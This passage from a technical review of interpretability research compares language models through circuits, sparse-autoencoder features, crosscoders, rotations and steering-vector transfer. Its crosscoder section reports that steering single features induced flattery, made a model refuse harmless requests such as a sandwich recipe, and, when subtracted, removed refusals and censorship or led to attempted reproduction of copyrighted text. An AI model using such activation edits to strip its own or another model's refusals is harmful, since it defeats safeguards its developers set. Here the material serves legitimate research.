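| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of versions of the indirect-object task had circuits that transferred in both directions. Some failures may be slight, because any shortfall beyond the noise counts as a failure, but others were large. On a task about which object is in which box, a Qwen circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

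A good score doesn't prove that a circuit represents one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from Llama using a mix of addition problems and the box task. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The combined circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together.

So if one team studies GPT-2 with two-person sentences and another studies Llama with three-person sentences, the circuits they find may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Xu avoided this by giving all three models the same prompts. Differences in prompts could still explain some of the difference between his results and those of Tigges and colleagues, who also selected heads and measured success differently.

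A second problem is that a circuit may have little to do with its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate every part's importance at once instead of patching each in turn. They then checked whether the same parts recur from one example to the next (consistency) and whether ablating a task's circuit hurts that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does (specificity).

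| Measure | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Finding the same large components in two models may therefore show only that both have components that serve many tasks.

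The choice of method affected the circuits even more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an overlap of 0.23, meaning that of all the parts in either circuit, 23% were in both. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing one model's EAP-IG circuit with another's RelP circuit would therefore be close to meaningless.

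The lack of specificity may come from counting components instead of connections. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also used EAP-IG, but compared the connections between components in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" produced similar circuits when the task was to calculate the answer. Spelling out an expression produced a different circuit from calculating it, even though the input was the same. The circuits for grammar tasks were largely separate from those for arithmetic. Many tasks may share the same heads and MLPs while the connections between them are more specialised, in which case a comparison of two models should include the connections.

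### Two code models with the same concepts in different layers

Programming languages make it easier to compare models without choosing a task first, because the grammar supplies a list of concepts. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, another single-author preprint, used 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust to compare Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The measurement for a concept such as the "for" loop takes three steps:

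1. Run many prompts that contain a real "for" loop and vary everything else. Keep the neurons that are active on all of them.
2. Do the same with prompts in which the word "for" appears only in a comment, a string or a variable name.
3. Calculate the share of the first set of neurons that is missing from the second.

If 1,000 neurons respond to real loops and 800 of them also respond to the bare word (invented numbers), the share is 200/1,000, or 0.2. A higher share means more of the model's circuitry responds to the concept rather than to the keyword.

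The concepts with the most dedicated circuitry were largely the same in both models. The rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would be an identical ranking. But in both programming languages, concept-specific activity peaked at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The circuits also grew differently. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits grew sharply in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's stayed nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly.

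Wilam concludes that universality holds for the content of representations but not for how models organise their computation. The measurements don't fully support the first claim, because two models can have the same share of neurons dedicated to loops and still compute different things with those neurons. The ranking may also reflect the languages more than the models, because Wilam finds that concepts with ambiguous keywords get less dedicated circuitry, and a keyword is equally ambiguous for every model.

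The difference in layers also needs checking, because Wilam uses the same threshold for both models at every layer, counting a neuron as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. If one model's activations are larger, or grow faster from layer to layer, its circuits will seem to appear earlier. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passed the threshold.

If the result holds up under that check, researchers could reasonably use a list of concepts from one code model as a starting point for studying another, but they would need to find the relevant layers again. For example, an edit that works at layer 18 in Qwen would probably need to be made at a different layer in DeepSeek.

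## Matching dictionaries of features between models

Superposition makes individual neurons awkward units for comparing models, so many recent comparisons use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, each meant to represent a single feature. Researchers can then check whether another model's dictionary contains the same features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

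An SAE takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a number for each feature, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights.
2. These numbers form the code. There are far more of them than x has dimensions (24,576 for a stream of 768, for example), but nearly all are zero, which makes the code sparse.
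3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity in the code, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, or by setting only the third to 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. With λ = 12, activating nothing would give a lower loss, because the error would be 25 while the penalty for the second code would be 60. Many newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs,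 replace the penalty by keeping only the k largest values.

The SAE's features have index numbers but no labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used ten passages per feature and had Claude 4.1 Opus write the description. They then gave Claude the description and a mix of those ten passages and ten random ones, and asked it which passages fit the description. They counted a feature as interpretable if at least 80% of Claude's judgements were correct.

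This test is lenient because random passages are easy to rule out. "China" and "censorship in China" might both pass as labels for the same feature. A label also describes what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output. One feature in the study was labelled as being about OpenAI as an organisation, but strengthening it made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

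### Pairing features by what activates them

Researchers usually pair features across models in the way that Gurnee and colleagues paired neurons, by correlating their activations on the same text. Here is an invented example with three features from model A and three from model B:

| Token | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
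| Paris | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations between the columns are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.49 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| A2 | −0.49 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| A3 | 0.97 | −0.50 | −0.32 |

Features A1 and B2 both respond to days and match perfectly, even though A1's values are twice as large. A3 and B1 both respond to cities. A2 responds to weather, but its best partner, B3, responds only to snow. The procedure always returns a best partner, so the researcher has to decide whether the score of 0.63 for A2 and B3 is high enough to count as a match.

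Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the first comparison of feature dictionaries between models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), using two one-layer models. They found features in the two dictionaries that activated on the same concepts. But one-layer models are a very limited test, and the researchers compared features one at a time and did not examine whether the two models arranged them similarly.

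### Whether paired features have the same arrangement

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took up that question in a paper they have since revised. Their hypothesis is that two dictionaries can contain different features and still have a similar geometry, so that rotating one space would roughly line it up with the other. They compared eight pairs of models, mainly from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. For each pair of layers, they took four steps:

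1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each feature with its most highly correlated counterpart.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that don't share at least one of their top five tokens. Also discard cases where several features have the same partner.
3. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining pairs.
4. Repeat the comparison with the same features paired at random.

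Their main measure for step 3 is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It compares two tables, one per model, that list the models' feature directions so that the same row in both tables represents the same pair of features. SVCCA first reduces each table to its main directions of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of the columns in each table so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats this for further weighted sums and averages the correlations.

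For example, three features might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in the first model and, rotated by a quarter turn, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The first column of the first model's table is 1, 0, 0.6, and so is the second column of the second model's table. The other two columns differ only in sign, which a negative weight corrects, so the SVCCA score is 1. But three pairs are too few for a real test, because the weights could fit any three rows equally well, even in the wrong order. The score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random pairings.

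Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for matched feature pairs and 0.009 for random ones. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of a model never matched another layer significantly better than chance. A second measure, which is higher when features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, was only 0.195 for the same Gemma layers and 0.0004 for random pairings, so the arrangements of features are related but far from identical.

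Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that share a topic. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for random pairings in brackets.

| Topic | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
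| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma, which rests on 21 features.

The scores apply only to the feature pairs left after filtering, typically about 20% of the total, and both features in each of these pairs responded to at least one common token. Features that matched well in activation weren't always arranged similarly, since some sets of pairs with an average correlation around 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

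The two Llama models, Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, are successive releases with the same number of layers and dimensions, yet they scored only 0.3 at layer 25, even after filtering removed 93% of the pairs. Later layers scored lower in the other families too. But one Llama SAE had twice as many features as the other and used a different activation function, so some of the mismatch may come from the SAEs. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer and developer, so their results don't show whether Llama's features match Qwen's.

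### A transformer and a model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with very different designs, the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba with 130 million parameters. Mamba carries forward a fixed-size state and updates it at every token, instead of using attention heads. Before each update, a short convolution blends the current token with the few before it.

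The Mamba and Pythia models share a tokenizer and a training dataset, which removes two common obstacles to comparison. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. They found the best-correlated Mamba feature for each Pythia feature, using a million tokens of text. They then repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

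| What changed | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAE training and the model's seed | 0.76 |
| SAE training and the model's architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average only slightly more than changing the SAE's seed did. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 appeared even between SAEs trained on the same language model, so that part can't be attributed to differences between Pythia and Mamba.

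More than 30% of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, while individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Matching features were also at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one word, suffix, digit or punctuation mark. Both models process the same tokens, so it would be surprising if their dictionaries lacked such features. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but to different examples of it. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The average correlation is therefore weak evidence about abstract features, which matter more for safety.

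The search may also favour Mamba slightly. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so it has about 590,000 candidate partners instead of 295,000, and a larger pool makes a high correlation by chance more likely. Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons to correct for chance matches, but the averages above include no equivalent correction.

Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find out how Mamba copies a repeated sequence. In the earlier example, "plum desk river plum", a transformer records at "desk" that the previous token was "plum". In Mamba, the convolution combines "plum" and "desk" one token later, at "river", and layer 17 stores the combination in its state. The model retrieves "desk" from that state when it reaches the second "plum". Replacing layer 17's state reduced the correct token's logit the most. Replacing layer 20's state had a weaker effect, and replacing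 the state of any other layer had little effect.

This is a functional match in Trott's sense, since both models store which token followed which and look it up later. But they use different parts and store the pair at different positions in the text. Wang and colleagues call Mamba's delay "off by one" and can't explain it, given that the model could in principle store the pair at "desk". A researcher who looked only for heads that attend to the previous token would have missed Mamba's version.

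### Different dictionaries from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raise the main objection to all these comparisons. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. If SAEs recover the features the model uses, the two dictionaries in each pair should contain nearly the same entries.

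Because both SAEs were trained on the same model, their directions lie in the same space and can be compared directly. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

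In Pythia-160M, 42% of the roughly 33,000 dictionary features were shared, compared with only 30% of the roughly 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result, so the matching algorithm doesn't explain why the dictionaries differ.

Many unshared features were interpretable. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well the description identified matching text. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Features shared by more runs were easier to interpret on average, but discarding all the others would remove many meaningful ones.

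An SAE can divide the same activations in several reasonable ways. One run might learn separate features for rain and snow, while another learns one for weather and one for cold. Both could reconstruct the activations about equally well. The loss has many local minima, and the random seed determines which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a model's activations rather than a complete list of its features.

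A mismatch between two models' dictionaries is weak evidence that the models differ. If two dictionaries trained on the same model share 42% of their features, two identical models could also score 42%. The score shows a real difference only if it is lower than the agreement between dictionaries trained on a single model, measured in the same way. A match is more informative, because two unrelated features are unlikely to activate on the same tokens across a large text. But it may show only that both models can recognise a particular word.

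A shared seed can also make SAEs agree when they otherwise would not. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another study match SAEs from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### Replies to the objection

Paulo and Belrose found that GPT-2 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, even when their codes were equally sparse. Earlier studies reported that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with the penalty. The penalty may also help explain the high agreement in the Mamba study, which used it too. But consistent features aren't necessarily accurate, since a training method could produce the same errors every time.

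Training for longer increased the overlap, but adding more features reduced it. Large models presumably need large dictionaries, so comparisons between frontier models may be the least stable.

Training more SAEs could help separate the stable features from the others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur very reliably and others almost never. The most frequently active features tended to recur in every run. Researchers could compare models using only this stable core, but they would lose many rare features.

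Some researchers train dictionaries to be consistent with each other. Paulo and Belrose report that Marks and colleagues (2024) improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. This should make the two dictionaries agree more, but comparing them with a third SAE trained without the alignment would better test whether the features are stable.

Lan and colleagues propose instead that the overall arrangement of features can match even where individual features don't. Their results support this for the features that pass their filters, but they too acknowledge that a notable share of features is specific to individual SAEs.

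### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids having to match two finished dictionaries by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and until recently researchers had applied it only to a model and a fine-tuned version of itself. A standard crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives one activation from each.
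2. For every feature, it computes a number from each model's activation, averages the two, and keeps only the strongest features.
3. It rebuilds both activations from the same code. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model.

The lengths of these two directions show which model a feature helps rebuild. If they are 3 in model A and 1 in model B, the feature's relative norm for A is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and 1 means it contributes only to A.

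Standard crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In their main version, 5% of the 131,072 features could be used only for the first model, 5% only for the second, and 90% for both. They chose these shares before training, so the 90% doesn't measure how much the two models have in common.

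The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. The models in each pair use different tokenizers, so "1989" might be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of identical text and used the activation at the last token of each stretch. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

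The shared part of the Llama–Qwen dictionary seems to connect corresponding features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used it to translate a steering vector for flattery from Llama to Qwen, Qwen also became excessively agreeable. They don't report what share of their features the two models actually have in common.

### Checking the exclusive features by steering

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token (positive steering) or subtract it (negative steering). The clearest exclusive features were:

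| Exclusive to | Feature | Positive steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Defends the government's positions | Answers questions it otherwise refuses |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Asserts that the United States is superior | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses harmless requests, including a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce copyrighted text |
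| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT | No clear effect reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Produces propaganda-like answers | Removes censorship |

Qwen normally declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989 in Chinese history. With negative steering, it described the protests and their violent suppression.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features from earlier research but hadn't known about the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can reveal something new. After negative steering, GPT-OSS mostly invented the text instead of reciting it, so the feature controls refusal rather than memory. The DeepSeek result is weaker as a replication because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, and both comparisons may have found the same underlying feature.

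To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the two models' residual streams to translate the feature's direction. They steered the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated the similarity of the resulting changes from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the features in the table scored 5, the maximum.

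A high exclusivity score can also mean that the translation failed. One feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This feature counted as highly exclusive, although Qwen can presumably represent a floating island. Other features with the maximum score concerned hiking trails in Llama and leap years in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken rightly claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept.

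The exclusive sets also overlapped in content. Claude flagged 251 interpretable Qwen features and 351 Llama features as potentially important. Most concerned general safety topics, and both sets included features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules. The researchers suspect that many of these are false positives. In a simulation where they knew which features were exclusive, reserving space for exclusive features recovered more of them but usually also produced more false positives.

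The crosscoder's own seed matters as well. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen version three times with the same 5% shares:

| Exclusive feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's political status | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 |
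| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 |

Even the first row depends on a judgement about which labels describe the same feature. The label in one run was about the persecution of Chinese activists and religious groups, while the label in another was about authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported no American exceptionalism feature in Llama, although the model was the same.

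## Moving features and steering vectors from one model to another

Jiralerspong and Bricken's flattery vector still worked after they moved it from Llama to Qwen. Transfer is a stricter test than matching features, because the feature must have the same effect in the second model. It requires a map from one model's activations to the other's, and the simplest kind of map that works suggests how similar the two models are.

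### Rotations and linear maps

To fit a map, researchers usually run the same text through both models and collect a pair of activations for each token. After subtracting each model's average, they put model A's vectors in the rows of a table X and model B's in the rows of a table Y. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation R (or mirror image) that brings XR as close as possible to Y. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align languages, gives the solution:

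XᵀY = UΣVᵀ
R = UVᵀ

The first line is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes (Σ) and another rotation. The second line drops the stretch.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions and four tokens:

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

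XᵀY has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). It stretches by factors of 8 and 2, and setting both factors to 1 gives R, a quarter turn with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R fits all four tokens exactly and maps the steering vector (1, 1) in model A to (−1, 1) in model B.

Now suppose model B puts tokens 3 and 4 three times as far out, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The best rotation is still a quarter turn, but it no longer sends these two tokens to their positions in model B. A general linear map can stretch as well as rotate, so it can fit all the tokens by sending (x, y) to (−3y, x). It sends the steering vector to (−3, 1), about 27 degrees from the direction the rotation gives. Many researchers also add a constant vector, which makes the map affine.

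If a rotation converts one model's activations into the other's, the two models arrange their activations with the same distances and angles. If only a more general linear map works, both models contain the information but may scale some properties differently. Success with a neural network is weaker evidence, because the network can do some of the conversion itself. Even a rotation has to be tested on new data, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers and can overfit.

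Stretching also means that steering vectors and probes have to be translated differently. A steering vector is added to an activation, so researchers can apply the map to it directly. A probe computes a score from an activation, so researchers have to translate model B's activations back into model A's terms before applying it. With the stretched map, a probe for x + y in model A becomes the direction (−1/3, 1) in model B, while the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (−3, 1). Under a pure rotation, both would become (−1, 1).

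### One rotation between two seeds

McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that models of the same design trained from different seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, studied nine seeds of Pythia-70M and a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The small transformer reads sequences of brackets and outputs each token's type, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence is valid so far. The five main seeds of this transformer share frozen input and output weights.

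McCann first trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared their decoder directions. In the later layers of the bracket model and the middle layers of Pythia, at least 98% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In those Pythia layers, the best matches had an average similarity between 0.91 and 0.93.

McCann then used one seed's SAE to reconstruct another seed's activations, and measured the explained variance:

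explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error / squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. Without a rotation, the borrowed SAE scored below 0 at every internal point of the bracket model and in most of Pythia. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation for each pair of seeds at each point in the network and repeated the test.

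| Measure | Bracket model: unrotated | Bracket model: rotated | Pythia-70M: unrotated | Pythia-70M: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activity in the two seeds | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

According to the paper's abstract, rotation brings reconstruction within 0.025 of what the SAE achieves on its own seed, but the conclusion gives that figure only for the bracket model. A second group of bracket models with no shared weights gave similar results, with explained variance of 0.965 to 0.987 after rotation.

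The fitted rotations also look random. A standard measure of how far a rotation is from no rotation at all averaged 31.99 in Pythia, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The finer structure of the rotations matched the random prediction too. This fits the earlier argument that two models need not use the same coordinates in the residual stream. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 precedent in image networks, where Csiszárik and colleagues aligned the later layers of networks from different seeds as accurately with a rotation as with a general linear map.

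### Why the cosine score can mislead

The encoder determines when a feature is active, so a score that compares only decoders can be high even if the encoder activates the feature at the wrong times in the second model. McCann is right that researchers should test the whole SAE.

But a rotation of the residual stream turns encoders and decoders alike, so it should have made the decoder scores low too. With 4,096 randomly oriented features in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.16, far below 0.91. The paper doesn't explain why the decoder scores stayed high. The SAEs may all have started from the same random directions, with many features barely moving during training. If so, the high scores would reveal little about the language models. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about SAEs that share a seed.

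McCann also describes decoder cosine as the standard score in this field. But Bricken and colleagues, Lan and colleagues, and Wang, Ge and colleagues all paired features from different models by what activates them, which a rotation doesn't affect.

The restored reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks. McCann gave the bracket model's SAEs random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Because an SAE can score almost as well on such noise as on real activations, an explained variance of 0.98 after rotation mainly shows that the rotation lined up the directions in which the activations vary most.

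The correlations in the table are a better test of whether the features themselves carry over. They come from applying the same SAE to both models, so disagreement between SAEs can't explain a low value. In Pythia, rotation raised the correlations from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. A rotation explains much of the difference between seeds, but most features still behave differently in the second model.

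Individual components carried over poorly too. McCann aligned the weights of the bracket models as closely as possible, then used the effect of ablating each of ten components in one seed to predict the effects in another. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. Even a good map between residual streams doesn't show that two models share circuits.

### Steering vectors without the rotation

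McCann built steering vectors from the difference between average activations on two kinds of input, and added them without rotation to models trained from other seeds. In the bracket models, a vector for the number of open brackets worked equally well in the other seeds, probably because the shared output weights fix that direction. A vector that hides invalid sequences had to be about four times as strong to work in other seeds. A third vector, which strengthens the signal for closing brackets, damaged other seeds at a strength that had no effect on the seed it came from.

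McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in Pythia, whose seeds share no weights. Each vector changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the metric used, measures how much the predictions changed and not in which direction. The simpler reading is that an unrotated vector points somewhere arbitrary in the second model and disrupts it.

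According to the abstract, one rotation transfers steering vectors between models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the paper, McCann lists better steering after rotation as a prediction whose failure could prove the account wrong. McCann hasn't tested models with 10 billion parameters or more, and invites other researchers to repeat the experiment on them and to check the claim of randomness.

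### Rotations between larger models

The closest test of that prediction is Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). They used 17 models of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two families on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

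Murphy and Brostow tested how steering a model towards one word affects other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and should have less effect on "carburetor". They steered each model with a rotated vector and then with its own vector for the same word, and correlated the two sets of changes across 2,499 other words.

| Map between families | Middle layers | Late layers |
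|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| General linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| General linear map, using only the output vocabularies | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation therefore keeps about 92% of what the linear map achieves, across families and in models much larger than Pythia-70M. This supports McCann's general idea much more strongly than the original experiments do. But the third row shows that similar output vocabularies account for much of the agreement. The vectors also stand for single words, which are probably easier to transfer than a disposition such as honesty.

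Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation. These models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect this rescaling, but stretching it in one direction does, so the angles inside each model are not arbitrary. Comparing angles between two models is therefore meaningful, but this doesn't explain why the angles agree.

A linear map can also fit the activations better but transfer less. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained separately on different languages. The nearest vector in the second model was the correct counterpart 88.7% of the time after one rotation, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Affine maps and small neural networks had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but found the correct counterpart less often, because they distorted the angles between vectors.

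### Stitching a small model to a larger one

Model stitching runs text through the first layers of one model, maps the activations into a second model, and finishes the computation there. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The table gives the loss on ordinary text; lower is better.

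| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Starts in small, ends in large | Starts in large, ends in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. That is fair for GPT-2, where the stitched model does about as well as the small model alone, but generous for Gemma, where starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model gives a higher loss than using either model alone. The stitched Gemma model has a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the intact 9B model, so it typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the 9B model does.

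They then moved three kinds of object through the maps:

- **SAEs.** A transferred SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained went from 0.21 to 0.42. The transferred SAE can detect features only in the part of the larger space that the smaller model's activations reach. It was still a useful starting point, and reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE for Pythia-160M by 30% to 50%.
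- **Probes.** Classifiers trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on translated activations from Pythia-160M as classifiers trained on the larger model directly, averaged over eight datasets.
- **Steering vectors.** Vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked on average, but the average hides a split. For some languages the transferred vector was about as good as the model's own, and for others it did almost nothing. More common languages did better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

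Similarly, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small also switched one off in GPT-2 medium. But in the larger model it also switched another head on, so transferring a feature can introduce a side effect.

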